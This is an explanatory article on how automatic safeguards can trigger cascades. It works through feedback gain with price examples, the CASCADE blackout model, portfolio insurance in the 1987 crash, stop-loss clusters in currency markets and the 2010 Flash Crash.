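# Risk controls that trigger cascades: portfolio insurance, stop-losses and protective trips

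## How can a safeguard for one participant endanger all of them?

A risk control, or safeguard, is a rule or device that acts automatically to limit the harm one participant in a system can suffer or cause. A stop-loss order sells an investor's shares once the price falls to a level the investor has set. A protective relay measures electrical conditions on a power line and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line when they become dangerous. Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, build in similar stops. A safeguard trips when it acts, and its threshold is the measured value at which it trips.

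A safeguard usually protects its owner by limiting an investor's loss or keeping a power line from overheating. But the investor's sale also pushes the share price down a little, and disconnecting the line moves its power to other lines. A price or a voltage is a shared variable when many safeguards respond to it and their actions change it. One participant's protection can then move the next participant closer to a threshold. A cascade is a sequence of trips in which earlier trips cause later ones, and it can happen without any part malfunctioning. *Initial review of methods for cascading failure analysis* (Baldick, Chowdhury, Dobson and colleagues, 2008), a survey for the engineering body IEEE, lists both correct and incorrect reactions by protection devices among the ways a blackout spreads from one component to the next.

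London's Millennium Bridge swayed sideways under thousands of pedestrians on its opening day, 10 June 2000. People sway slightly as they walk, and in a crowd walking at random the sways cancel out. But when the deck moved, people shifted their stance at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushed the deck further and made them shift harder. Each change of stance was a sensible safeguard for the person who made it. The shared variable was the deck's sideways motion, and the threshold was the amount of motion that made a walker feel unsteady. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) uses the episode to introduce risk that arises or grows inside a system through its participants' reactions. In later tests by the bridge's engineers, the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the deck, then grew sharply when ten more were added.

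Danielsson and Shin describe the same loop in financial markets. Traders whose losses bring them to their trading limits have to sell, the sales lower the price, and the lower price brings other traders to their limits. Danielsson and Shin expect little or no feedback when a trader is small relative to the market, or when the active traders hold diverse positions. On most days, most stop-loss orders trip without affecting anyone else.

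### A price with a threshold every 50 cents

A cascade requires many safeguards that respond to the same variable at closely spaced thresholds. Each trip must also push the variable towards the next threshold, and the system must have too little capacity to absorb the push.

In a simple example, a share trades at $100 and its holders have sell thresholds 50 cents apart, one holder at each, starting at $99.50. Each forced sale lowers the price by 40 cents. Bad news then lowers the price by $2. At $98.00 four holders have reached their thresholds and sell, which lowers the price by another $1.60 and past three more thresholds. The selling continues in dwindling rounds until sixteen holders have sold and the price stops at $91.60, ten cents above the next threshold. The news caused $2.00 of the $8.40 fall, and the safeguards caused the other $6.40.

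Now put two holders at each threshold and change nothing else.

| Round | One holder per threshold: sales | Price afterwards | Two holders per threshold: sales | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 0 | $98.00 | 0 | $98.00 |
| 1 | 4 | $96.40 | 8 | $94.80 |
| 2 | 3 | $95.20 | 12 | $90.00 |
| 3 | 2 | $94.40 | 20 | $82.00 |
| 4 | 2 | $93.60 | 32 | $69.20 |
| 5 | 1 | $93.20 | 50 | $49.20 |
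| 6 | 1 | $92.80 | 80 | $17.20 |
| 7 to 9 | 3 | $91.60, selling stops | all that remain | zero |

Feedback gain, the average number of further trips that one trip causes, explains the difference between the two halves of the table. Each sale lowers the price by 40 cents, and thresholds are 50 cents apart, so with one holder at each threshold, a sale sets off 0.8 further sales on average. Each round is therefore smaller than the last, apart from rounding, and the selling dies out. With two holders at each threshold, a sale sets off 1.6 further sales on average, so the rounds grow until the selling reaches every threshold.

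When the gain is below one, the rounds form a geometric series, so the total fall is roughly the shock divided by one minus the gain. Here that is $2 divided by 0.2, or $10. The actual fall is smaller because thresholds come in steps and the price happened to stop between two of them. The estimate is still a fair guide to sensitivity, since a shock ten cents larger would have caused one more sale and a fall 50 cents deeper.

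The 40 cents depends on the market's capacity to absorb sales. With enough buyers, each forced sale would move the price by only 20 cents, and the crowded market with two holders per threshold would return to a gain of 0.8. The price would follow the first path to $91.60, with 32 sales instead of 16. In a real market, the price move per sale isn't fixed. Bargain hunters may step in as the price falls, which lowers the gain, or frightened buyers may withdraw, which raises it at the worst time. Physical models also require some capacity to absorb load. In one family of models that *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) reviews, overloaded nodes shed their load to their neighbours, and the whole network fills up unless some of that load leaves it.

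The spacing of thresholds has a well-studied counterpart in the strength of materials: a bundle of fibres under a slowly growing load. Each fibre has its own breaking point, and when one breaks, its share of the load passes to those still intact. According to *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a bundle whose breaking points vary widely takes damage gradually, because the stronger fibres can carry the load that the weaker ones drop. With moderate variation, the bursts of breakage grow larger as collapse approaches. If the fibres are all alike, the first few breaks can bring down the whole bundle with no earlier bursts as a warning. Experience may therefore not reveal the danger of identical safeguards, since there can be no sign of trouble before the shock that trips them all.

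A trip can also calm a system. Suppose that each holder's rule buys at the threshold where it used to sell, and that each purchase raises the price by 40 cents. The $2 shock then sets off four purchases, the price climbs back to $99.60, and nobody else reaches a threshold. The gain is now negative. But if each purchase raised the price by a full dollar, the four would take it to $102, creating a new disturbance for anyone with a threshold above the starting price. Grid operators also use trips to calm a system. Baldick and colleagues quote a North American standard under which an operator short of generation or transmission capacity must cut off some customers "rather than risk an uncontrolled failure". Disconnecting customers takes load off the lines, whereas disconnecting a loaded line shifts its load onto the lines that remain.

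### The CASCADE model

Real thresholds are unevenly spaced, and nobody knows exactly where they all are. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2003) built a model called CASCADE, in which each component's distance from its limit is random, in *A probabilistic loading-dependent model of cascading failure and possible implications for blackouts*. The model has *n* identical components that all fail at the same load.

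1. Give each component a random starting load, with every value between a minimum and a maximum equally likely.
2. Add an initial disturbance *D* to the load of every component.
3. Every component whose load now exceeds the failure load fails.
4. For each new failure, add a fixed amount *P* to the load of every component, and go back to step 3. Stop when a round brings no new failure.

Their illustration has five components with starting loads of 8, 6, 7, 4 and 1 and a failure load of 9.5. Each failure adds 1 to the load of every remaining component. A disturbance adds 3 to every load, raising them to 11, 9, 10, 7 and 4, and the first and third components fail. Those two failures add 2 to each remaining component, so the second rises from 9 to 11 and fails. Its failure raises the fourth from 9 to 10, and the fourth fails too. The cascade ends with the fifth component at 8 and the other four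 failed, although the disturbance alone would have caused only two failures.

The price example works the same way as the case with random margins, except that its margins are evenly spaced. In both, the cascade stops at the smallest number of trips whose combined push, added to the shock, is enough to trip exactly that many safeguards. The selling therefore stopped at 16 rather than the 20 that the quick estimate implies.

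Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, supplied the link to feedback gain. When components are many and each push is small, CASCADE behaves almost like a branching process, the mathematics of family lines in which every member has a random number of children. The average number of children per failure, written λ, is the gain:

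λ = *nP* / (maximum starting load − minimum starting load)

The gain, λ, is the extra load each failure puts on each other component, multiplied by how densely the components are packed across the range of loads. If the disturbance causes θ failures on average, the expected total is θ / (1 − λ) as long as λ stays below one. A gain of 0.5 doubles the initial damage, 0.8 multiplies it by five, and 0.95 multiplies it by twenty, so a small increase in gain adds far more failures when the gain is already close to one.

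*A Loading-Dependent Model of Probabilistic Cascading Failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2005) calculates what happens among 1,000 components when each failure causes about one more on average. It keeps the initial disturbance and the load each failure adds to the other components fixed while raising the average load, which squeezes the components into a narrower band below the limit.

- At a gain of 0.5, large cascades are exponentially rare, much as they would be if components failed independently.
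- At a gain of one, the probability of exactly *r* failures falls only as a power of *r*, with an exponent of about −1.4 (the theory for very large systems gives −1.5). A cascade of 100 failures is then some 25 to 30 times rarer than one of ten, where an exponential law would make it all but impossible. The chance that all 1,000 fail is still only 0.003.
- At a gain of two, the chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.80. Small cascades remain possible, but middling ones disappear, because any cascade that gets that far goes on to the end.

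Even at a gain of two, the disturbance has a 0.14 chance of tripping nothing. A gain above one therefore makes a runaway possible but not certain. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for networks in which each member reacts only to its neighbours. A cascade parameter above one shows that a tiny seed can spread widely, but not how likely this is or how large the cascade will be.

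At a gain of one, the probability of a cascade declines slowly with its size, so large cascades contribute a substantial part of the total risk if cost rises in proportion to the number of failures. If cost rises faster than the 1.5th power of that number, they contribute more than the small ones. Fifteen years of North American blackout records show a similar heavy tail, with an exponent that Dobson and colleagues put roughly between −1 and −2. The model and the records agree only in the shape of the distribution. CASCADE does not model the grid's wires or the timing of failures, and its developers call it much too simple to represent a real grid in detail.

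Their proposed design rule is to keep λ below a chosen ceiling of less than one. A grid that follows this rule must carry less power than it could. Because λ depends on *n* as well as on *P*, a very large number of very weak interactions can raise the gain as much as a few strong ones, even if each looks harmless on its own. They also calculated the effect of an obvious precaution, keeping every component a little further from its limit. In their example, this raised the chance of no failure at all from 0.37 to 0.90, but it also made the tail of large cascades slightly heavier, because the same components now sat in a narrower band of loads.

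The gain is an average over components that differ. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) notes that losing a large, heavily loaded line is likely to bring down more components than losing a small one. In the simulations in *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (2026), failures spreading within a confined area could start a general collapse while the gain across the whole system was still below one. A gain below one for a whole market or grid therefore does not show that every part of it is safe. Still, the threshold of one has held up well elsewhere. *Interdependent-Network Criticality without a Second Network* (2026) simulated vanadium dioxide, a material that can switch from insulator to metal, and found that runs whose branching factor rose above one early always ended in a runaway loss of resistance, while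 runs that stayed below one remained insulating.

### Many trips without a cascade

If the push *P* is zero in CASCADE, the disturbance still makes some components fail, possibly many, but no failure adds load to another, so the process ends after one round. This is a common-mode trip, in which several safeguards trip together because they share a design, an input or an update, rather than because one participant's trip causes another's.

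Engineers use different terms for the two. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), an international standard for car electronics, defines a cascading failure as one in which the failure of one element causes another to fail. In a common cause failure, two or more elements fail directly from a single event or root cause, and if they fail in the same manner, it is also a common mode failure. NERC, the reliability body for the North American grid, asks the owners of power lines to record the difference. Its *Transmission Availability Data System Data Reporting Instructions* (2025) describe two 230-kilovolt circuits that hang on the same towers. If a tornado takes out both, the outages are common mode. If a conductor on one circuit breaks and swings into the other, the second outage is dependent on the first. A log of times and line names could look much the same in both cases. The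 test is whether the second circuit would still have failed if the first had stayed up. It would have in the tornado, but not in the case of the broken conductor.

The distinction determines which remedy can work. Wider spacing between thresholds, or buyers with more money, lowers the gain and so weakens a cascade. Neither helps when sixteen holders' stop-loss orders rely on the same faulty price feed. If the feed shows $50 while the share trades at $100, all sixteen sell at once, however their thresholds are spaced between those prices. Only a second feed or a different design would have kept some of them from selling.

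A shared fault can start a cascade. Those sixteen mistaken sales, at 40 cents each, would lower the true price by $6.40, and that drop would then push holders with sound feeds to their own thresholds. In the branching formula, the shared fault raises θ, the number of trips in the first round, and the coupling between participants sets λ. When λ is 0.8, each additional first-round trip leads to an average of five trips in total, including itself.

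## How much of the 1987 crash did portfolio insurance cause?

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of the 1929 crash. Pension funds and other institutions then held $60 to $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, a safeguard that sells as the market falls. All of these safeguards responded to the same variable, the general level of share prices. These figures come from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission, which President Reagan set up after the crash. It concluded that portfolio insurance played a leading part in the crash. Other inquiries gave it a smaller part, and economists have argued about it since.

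### How the insurance works

Portfolio insurance copies the payoff of a put option, the right to sell an asset at a fixed price on a fixed date. Someone who owns shares and a put on them can lose only a limited amount. Puts on a whole portfolio were often expensive or unavailable, but Fischer Black and Myron Scholes showed in their 1973 paper on option pricing how to produce the same payoff by trading between shares and cash. To do this, an investor has to sell shares as prices fall and buy them as prices rise.

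Constant-proportion portfolio insurance sets the amount held in shares by a simple formula, without option theory. If a portfolio is worth 100 and its owner wants it never to drop below a floor of 90, the cushion is 10. The owner picks a multiplier, say 5, and keeps five times the cushion in shares, so 50 goes into shares and 50 stays in cash.

1. The market falls 10%. The shares are now worth 45 and the portfolio 95.
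2. The cushion has shrunk to 5, so the target for shares is 25.
3. The owner sells 20.

A further 10% fall cuts the value of the remaining shares from 25 to 22.5 and the cushion to 2.5, so the owner sells another 10. Under this rule the owner sells some shares at every step down, rather than all of them at one price as with a stop-loss order. If the market had initially risen by 10% instead of falling, the owner would have bought 20 under the same rule.

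The floor holds only if the owner can sell in time. Because the shares are worth five times the cushion, a fall of more than 20% between one trade and the next would take the portfolio below the floor. The S&P 500 fell 20.5% on 19 October. The seller of a real put has agreed in advance to bear the loss, but an owner who copies a put has to find buyers for the shares after prices have started falling.

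Most portfolio insurers traded index futures instead of shares. An index future is a contract to buy or sell a share index at a later date, at a price agreed now, and in 1987 it was cheaper and quicker to trade than hundreds of separate shares. Futures normally cost slightly more than the shares. When they cost less, index arbitrageurs can profit by buying futures and selling shares, which brings the two prices back together. An insurer's sale of futures in Chicago can therefore lead to a sale of shares in New York.

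### 14 to 20 October

News started the decline on Wednesday 14 October. The government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than investors expected, which pushed up interest rates, and members of a congressional committee filed a bill to remove tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Share prices fell, and portfolio insurers started to sell.

By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. According to the Brady Commission, a typical insurance formula required the sale of more than 20% of a portfolio after a fall of that size. Even on the low estimate of $60 billion insured, that meant $12 billion of sales. The insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could see that the insurers still had more to sell, and some sold ahead of them in the hope of buying back more cheaply.

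| Day | Change in the Dow, points | Insurers' futures sales | Share of all futures sales | Share leaving out market makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 14 | −95 | $0.5bn | 3% | 14% |
| Thu 15 | −57 | $1.0bn | 5% | 19% |
| Fri 16 | −108 | $2.1bn | 11% | 26% |
| Mon 19 | −508 | $4.0bn | 21% | 43% |
| Tue 20 | +102 | $2.8bn | 21% | 38% |

On Monday morning the New York Stock Exchange's specialists, dealers with a duty to keep trading orderly in particular shares, had at most $3 billion of buying power between them. Many faced so many sell orders that they did not open their shares for the first hour. The published index still used Friday's prices for those shares, so futures looked far cheaper relative to shares than they were. Arbitrageurs saw the apparent gap and sold shares. When the delayed shares opened much lower, the arbitrageurs hurried to buy the futures they needed, and both markets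 rallied.

The rally lasted until about 11:40. Between then and 2 p.m., portfolio insurers sold about $1.3 billion of futures, and those allowed to sell shares also sold $900 million of stock. One client sold shares in 13 batches of nearly $100 million each during the day. Arbitrageurs spread the selling pressure from Chicago's futures market to New York's stock market, and the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950.

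After 2 p.m. the exchange's electronic order system was so slow that many arbitrageurs gave up. Futures lost an important group of buyers and fell to 20 index points below the shares. Investors in New York took the gap as a sign that shares would fall further, and they stopped buying too. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes of trading.

The market rose sharply at the open on Tuesday, but the insurers resumed selling and futures fell 27% between 10:00 and 12:15. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted futures trading for 50 minutes. With most of the insurers cut off, the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This was the closest the week came to an experiment, but it wasn't a clean one, because the halt also removed the cheap futures that had been drawing buyers away from shares and the alarming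 gap between futures and share prices. The market began a lasting recovery around 2 p.m., after a series of large companies said they would buy back their own shares.

### Three verdicts

The Brady Commission blamed "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds, together with aggressive traders who sold ahead of them. On Monday the insurers sold $4 billion of futures and a little under $2 billion of shares, about a seventh of everything traded in the two markets. The Commission's tables of large traders show that the insurers sold $5.2 billion more than they bought that day. Mutual funds sold only about $0.1 billion more than they bought, and the aggressive traders were net buyers of about $1.5 billion. No other group in the tables came close to the insurers as a net seller, though the tables leave out small investors, and daily totals can hide traders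 who sold in the morning and bought in the afternoon.

Commodity Futures Trading Commission staff reached a different view in their *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity During October* (1988). They put hedging sales by institutions at 10 to 30% of daily futures volume on 16, 19 and 20 October. This is much lower than the Brady Commission's "over 40 percent" for Monday, mostly because the two figures use different denominators, as the last two columns of the table show.

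The staff also tested what they called the cascade theory, in which insurers sell futures, arbitrageurs respond by selling shares, and the lower share prices make the insurers sell again. They and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, collected the times of individual trades from sixteen large firms. If the theory were right, heavy insurance selling, heavy arbitrage and falling prices should have coincided, but on Monday they often did not. Arbitrage faded after 2 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall, and futures prices were not weakest in the half-hours when insurers were busiest. Arbitrageurs' sales made up only about 6% of the shares traded in New York that day.

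The staff then rebuilt the share index using only shares that were trading almost continuously. At 10 a.m. on Monday, futures were 10 to 12 points below the published index but close to level with the rebuilt one, so futures had not caused shares to fall that morning. Prices also stayed low after the programme trading stopped. On 26 October the Dow fell 157 points, although the firms reported no index arbitrage. The staff concluded that investors had changed their minds about what shares were worth.

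These findings are good evidence against arbitrage as the main route by which the selling spread, but weaker evidence about the role of the insurers themselves. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's own survey shows that insurance programmes sold 39.9 million shares directly in New York on Monday, without going through arbitrageurs. That was slightly more than the 37.5 million shares the arbitrageurs sold. A half-hour comparison also cannot detect people who sold because they expected the insurers to sell later.

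The SEC concluded that futures trading and related strategies were not the "sole cause" of the crash but were "a significant factor in accelerating and exacerbating the declines" (quoted in Shiller, 1988, *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*).

### Could such small sales move the whole market?

Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, two of the academics behind portfolio insurance, wrote in 1988 that insurers sold only about one share in every 500 on 19 October, and questioned whether that could lower the market by 20%. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2016), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, quote this as the standard view among economists. On this view, if shares are worth what their future profits justify, plenty of investors should be glad to buy after even a small fall.

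In *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, Gennotte and Leland (1990) model traders who use the price as evidence of what shares are worth. These traders cannot tell whether a seller has bad news or is following a formula. When selling by portfolio insurers pushes the price down, other traders partly mistake the fall for bad news, lower their own valuations and buy less than they otherwise would.

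A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether buyers know that the selling is mechanical. Suppose portfolio insurers have ten million shares to sell, and buyers will take five million for every dollar the price falls below their estimate of a share's value, which starts at $100. If buyers know the selling is mechanical, they keep their estimate at $100, and the price only has to fall to $98. If they don't know, suppose they treat 80 cents of every dollar's fall as bad news and lower their estimate by that much. Each dollar's fall then widens the gap between the price and their estimate by only 20 cents and attracts one million shares of buying, so the price has to fall to $90 to sell the same ten million shares.

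The insurers' rule makes the difference larger. If they sell another half a million shares for each dollar that the price falls, the price settles $2.22 down with informed buyers and $20 down with suspicious buyers. If they instead sell a million per dollar, the feedback gain with suspicious buyers reaches one, and those buyers can't absorb all the sales at any price.

In Gennotte and Leland's model, too, prices can drop abruptly with relatively little hedging. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, an article on an investment manager's website, reports their finding that insured assets worth 5% of the market can set off a 30% fall if nobody else knows what the insurers intend to do. In 1987 the insured share was somewhere between 2 and 4%.

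The model also suggests that it would help if portfolio insurers announced their sales in advance. Buyers would then know that the sales were not based on bad news, and would have time to raise money. The economist Merton Miller, who doubted that portfolio insurance deserved most of the blame, also thought that announcements might have brought buyers in sooner.

There are two reasons for caution. First, many people already knew about the strategy. The SEC had published a study describing a possible cascade, and on the day of the crash academics were at a conference on the danger of a "market meltdown". But most investors did not know how much selling was still to come and could not recognise a mechanical sale. Second, those who could estimate the remaining sales used that estimate to sell first, and an announcement would help them as well as the buyers. It would probably still be an improvement,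 since more buyers would be competing for the same bargain, but the benefit depends on who has money ready.

A later case also fits the model badly. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale secretly sold €50 billion of index futures that a rogue trader had accumulated. European shares fell 9.4%, slightly less than Kyle and Obizhaeva's method predicts for a sale of that size. The 1987 fall was about twice their prediction, although many people had expected the insurers to sell. Kyle and Obizhaeva call the contrast puzzling, but the two episodes differ in many other ways, including an emergency cut in American interest rates on the second day of the bank's sales.

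### Old habits, foreign markets and slow printers

Shiller doubts that portfolio insurance changed investors' behaviour much. People have always sold to cut their losses, and Leland himself wrote in 1980 that some traditional rules of thumb came close to the optimal strategy. In Shiller's survey just after the crash, 10.2% of institutions and about a tenth of wealthy individuals said they had some kind of stop-loss policy, while 5.5% of institutions said they used portfolio insurance. If he is right, many of the insured funds would have sold anyway, so their share of trading overstates the product's effect. Shiller puts more weight on the public mood. About half of the institutions and a third of the individuals said they had been thinking or talking about 1929 in the days before the crash.

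This is a strong argument against blaming portfolio insurance as a product, but only a weak one against blaming the mechanism, because investors who cut losses informally also sell into a falling market and add to the feedback. The survey also counts respondents rather than the money they managed, and insured assets had more than quadrupled during 1987. The Brady Commission found that pension funds typically bought more shares when they adopted formal insurance, because they expected to be able to get out, so they had more to sell.

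Foreign markets make it hard to argue that American portfolio insurance was the main cause of the crash, because countries with little portfolio insurance did worse. Peter Fortune, who reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston in 1993, describes a study by Richard Roll of 22 national stock markets. All 22 fell in October 1987, and the American market fell by less than others. Roll found no significant link between the size of a country's fall and whether it had index futures or options.

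New York usually led other markets, which partly explains why they crashed too, and the Brady Commission thought it predictable that they would follow. The worst falls in Tokyo and London came overnight, after New York's crash on Monday. London had already fallen 10% before New York opened on Monday, but a storm had closed it on Friday, so it was also catching up with New York's earlier losses. Gennotte and Leland's argument may apply even more strongly abroad, since investors in Tokyo were even less likely to know why Americans were selling. None of this explains why markets abroad fell further than New York. Local weaknesses must have mattered a good deal, and something other than portfolio insurance must have been able to turn a fall into a crash.

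Roll himself attributes the crash to a worldwide fall in expectations, but Fortune notes that nobody has identified news bad enough to cause one. Company insiders do not seem to have had such news either, since a study of more than 6,000 American firms found that managers bought unusually large amounts of their own companies' shares in the month of the crash.

Fortune places most of the blame on the stock exchange's machinery. On Monday the printers that delivered orders to the trading floor ran up to 75 minutes late, so specialists were matching new sell orders with buy orders that investors had placed before they knew how bad things were. Reported share prices were therefore too high. Futures prices were lower mostly because they were up to date, but the gap looked like a sign of a further collapse. Experienced traders understood this, but others saw the gap and sold. Fortune also cites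 a minute-by-minute study in which futures prices led share prices but share prices did not lead futures, whereas a cascade needs effects in both directions. The late reporting of share trades weakens that test, though, because it could have reversed the apparent order of events.

The delays probably made the afternoon much worse, but they do not explain why so many people wanted to sell. In the discussion printed with Shiller's paper, the economist Robert Hall remarks that if terrorists had shut the market down for a week, there would be no particular reason to expect prices to fall. The printers fell behind because there were so many orders, and insurers were among the largest sources of them. It is also hard to accept that futures prices were accurate. The December contract closed at 201.50 on Monday, 19% below the index's level of 249.16 when the contract expired two months later. Fortune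 calculates that an error this large should occur about once every three years, which seems to understate how unusual it was.

### The insurers' share

Kyle and Obizhaeva offer the most direct estimate. They start from more than 400,000 orders in individual shares, placed when institutions moved portfolios between managers, and work out how far an order of a given size moves the price. They then extend the result to the whole market. Their central idea is that a busy market runs on a faster clock. It handles in a day what a single share handles in months, so an order for half a day's trading is a far more extreme event there than in one company's shares. Their formula is:

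fall = 1 − exp[−0.0005 × (*V* / $40 million)^(1/3) × (*σ* / 2%)^(4/3) × *Q*]

Here *V* is the normal value of a day's trading in 2005 dollars, *σ* is the normal daily volatility, and *Q* is the amount sold as a percentage of a day's trading. During the crash the insurers sold $13.75 billion of futures and shares, or 67% of a normal day's trading. With *V* at $31.7 billion and *σ* at 1.35%, the predicted fall is about 17%. Other reasonable choices, such as subtracting the insurers' purchases or measuring volatility over a longer period, lower it to as little as 10%. The standard view of how shares respond to selling implies a fall of 0.63%. Prices actually fell 32% from Wednesday morning to midday on Tuesday.

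On these figures, the insurers' own sales account for roughly a third to a half of the crash. This is the best-supported answer, but it is imprecise. The same formula predicts a 46% fall for the 1929 crash, when prices actually fell 25%, so it can be wrong by a factor of about two. Kyle also served on the Brady Commission's staff, and the two economists call the insurers' role "dominant", which is a stronger claim than their numbers support.

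Portfolio insurers did not start the fall. Fortune estimates that the rise in interest rates by Friday justified a drop of about 6.4%, a fifth of the eventual total. If that is about right, and the insurers directly caused about a third to a half of the crash, other causes account for between a quarter and a half. These include other frightened sellers, traders who sold ahead of the insurers, and the breakdown of trading on Monday afternoon. The last two would have been smaller without the insurers, so the insurers' share including indirect effects is higher than a third to a half, but nobody has measured how much higher.

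The same numbers give a rough feedback gain of 0.3 to 0.5, since the gain is approximately the share of the total fall that feedback adds. The gain would have been higher if the insurers had sold as much as their formulas required. A 10% fall called for at least $12 billion of sales, which by Kyle and Obizhaeva's method would lower prices by a further 10 to 15%. That implies a gain of 1 to 1.5, enough for the selling to sustain itself until the insurers began to run out of shares. But the insurers fell behind on the required sales, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that many cut back or abandoned their programmes, some because futures had become too cheap to sell.

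## How do stop-loss orders set one another off?

Unlike the portfolio insurers who held back in 1987, investors who place a stop-loss order commit in advance to selling if the market reaches a stop price they choose. The order then becomes a market order, which the broker fills at once at the best price available, as the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on stop orders explains to small investors. The stop price determines when the sale happens but doesn't guarantee how much money it brings in.

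Suppose a share closes at $50 and its owner has a stop at $45. Bad news arrives overnight, and trading opens at $38. The order trips immediately and the owner gets about $38, or less if other sellers are ahead in the queue. A stop-limit order prevents this by adding a minimum price, but the owner can then no longer be certain of selling, according to *Understanding Order Types Can Save Time and Money*, a guide from FINRA, which oversees American brokers. With a limit of $44, the owner sells nothing at $38 and still holds the share if it drops to $25.

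The choice between a stop order and a stop-limit order also affects other investors. A plain stop order sells into a falling market however low the price already is, while a stop-limit order can never push the price below its own limit. A take-profit order trades against the price move, selling once the price has risen to a chosen level or buying once it has fallen to one. When a price falls, stop-losses add sellers and take-profits add buyers, so the strength of the feedback depends on which type is placed at the next price down.

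### Round numbers in the currency market

Currency traders often talk of stop-losses going off in waves. On 7 March 2002 the dollar fell more than 3% against the yen. Deutsche Bank told clients that there had been no news, and that Japanese sellers had tripped one wave of stop-losses as the rate fell past 130.50 yen and another at 130. Below 129.80, the rate dropped to 129.40 within seconds. Osler (2002), in *Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets*, quotes this account and tests whether such waves appear in the data.

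Osler studied the Royal Bank of Scotland's complete order book from August 1999 to April 2000, which contained 9,655 orders worth over $55 billion. Take-profit orders cluster exactly at round numbers, and stop-losses cluster just beyond them. By value, 9.9% of executed take-profit orders were at rates ending in 00, such as 123.00 yen, compared with 3.8% of executed stop-losses. Of executed stop-loss purchases, 14.3% were within ten points above a rate ending in 00 and 6.9% were within ten points below it. Stop-loss sales showed the opposite pattern, with 10.0% just below and 5.0% just above. A rate that rises to a round number therefore triggers take-profit sales and, if it keeps rising, stop-loss purchases just above that number.

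If these orders move the market, rates should turn back unusually often at round numbers and move unusually fast after crossing one. Osler looked for both effects in minute-by-minute quotes from January 1996 to April 1998, comparing rates ending in 00 or 50 with 10,000 sets of arbitrarily chosen levels.

| Currency pair | Average move in the 15 minutes after crossing: round number | Arbitrary level | Share of visits where the rate turned back: round number | Arbitrary level |
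|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar–mark | 0.061% | 0.054% | 59.3% | 54.8% |
| Dollar–yen | 0.069% | 0.060% | 60.1% | 57.3% |
| Dollar–pound | 0.049% | 0.046% | 58.1% | 56.6% |

All the differences are in the expected direction, and all are statistically significant except the last, the pound's tendency to turn back. They are also tiny. Rates crossed a round number about five times a day, but traders told Osler that large cascades happen at most once a week, so the averages mostly describe ordinary crossings.

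A single batch of stop-losses could make an exchange rate move faster after it reaches a cluster, without setting off a second batch. To look for successive waves, Osler compared stop-losses with take-profits. If stop-losses set off further stop-losses, their effect should be larger and last longer than that of take-profits. It was larger in all three currency pairs at 15 minutes and stayed detectable for an hour or more, while the extra reversals linked to take-profits faded within half an hour. Cluster size does not explain the difference, because the surplus of take-profits at rates ending in 00 was bigger than the surplus of stop-losses just beyond them. The evidence is weaker for falling rates than for rising ones, because the bank's book held no surplus of stop-loss sales just below rates ending in 00.

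The orders and the prices also come from different years, so Osler had to assume that traders clustered their orders similarly in both periods. She also says that the statistics cannot prove causation. Central bank intervention was the most obvious alternative explanation, but leaving out the months with reports or official talk of intervention in the yen barely changed the results. The effects were stronger in the New York afternoon, when trading is thinner and there are fewer counterparties to absorb the same orders.

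Traders think orders of $50 million or more can move a busy market. Perhaps the most worrying finding is that, at this size, stop-losses, which extend a price move, are bigger and more tightly packed than take-profits, which dampen it. About 62% of the value of these very large stop-losses was within ten points of a rate ending in 00, compared with 28% for very large take-profits. The largest stop-loss was worth nearly $450 million and the largest take-profit less than $200 million.

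In *The Role of Stop-Loss Orders in Market Efficiency and Stability*, Liston, Gretton and Lensky added stop-losses to a simulated market built on historical order data. Volatility rose, which created the potential for cascades with large price moves. This supports the idea that stop-losses can set one another off, but it doesn't show how often they do so in real markets.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

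On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At the low, the Dow was almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the SEC reconstructed the episode in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Among the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. They hold only small positions, and after accumulating about 3,300 contracts they sold some 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. They also traded rapidly with one another, which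 raised the volume and so made the program sell faster. By 2:45 bids for the E-mini totaled about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price had dropped more than 5% in under five minutes.

The formula that Kyle and Obizhaeva applied to the 1987 crash predicts that a sale of this size would lower prices by only about 0.6%, much less than the actual fall. They attribute the difference to the speed of the selling. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not start the crash and traded much as they had on earlier days. Their ordinary position limits were therefore enough to leave a large, fast seller in the futures market without buyers.

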